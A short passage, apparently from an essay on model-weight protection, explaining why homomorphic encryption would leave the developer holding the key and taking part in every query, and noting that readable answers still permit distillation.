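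Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so the user could do all the computation alone. But the answer is also encrypted, and in the standard schemes the key that decrypts it would also decrypt the weights. The developer would therefore have to keep the key and take part in every query. Both approaches assume that the encryption is sound and that the developer's share or key stays secret. This is probably the safest assumption, but it leaves the user with something much closer to an API than an open model. The user can also still use the answers for distillation, since they have to be readable.
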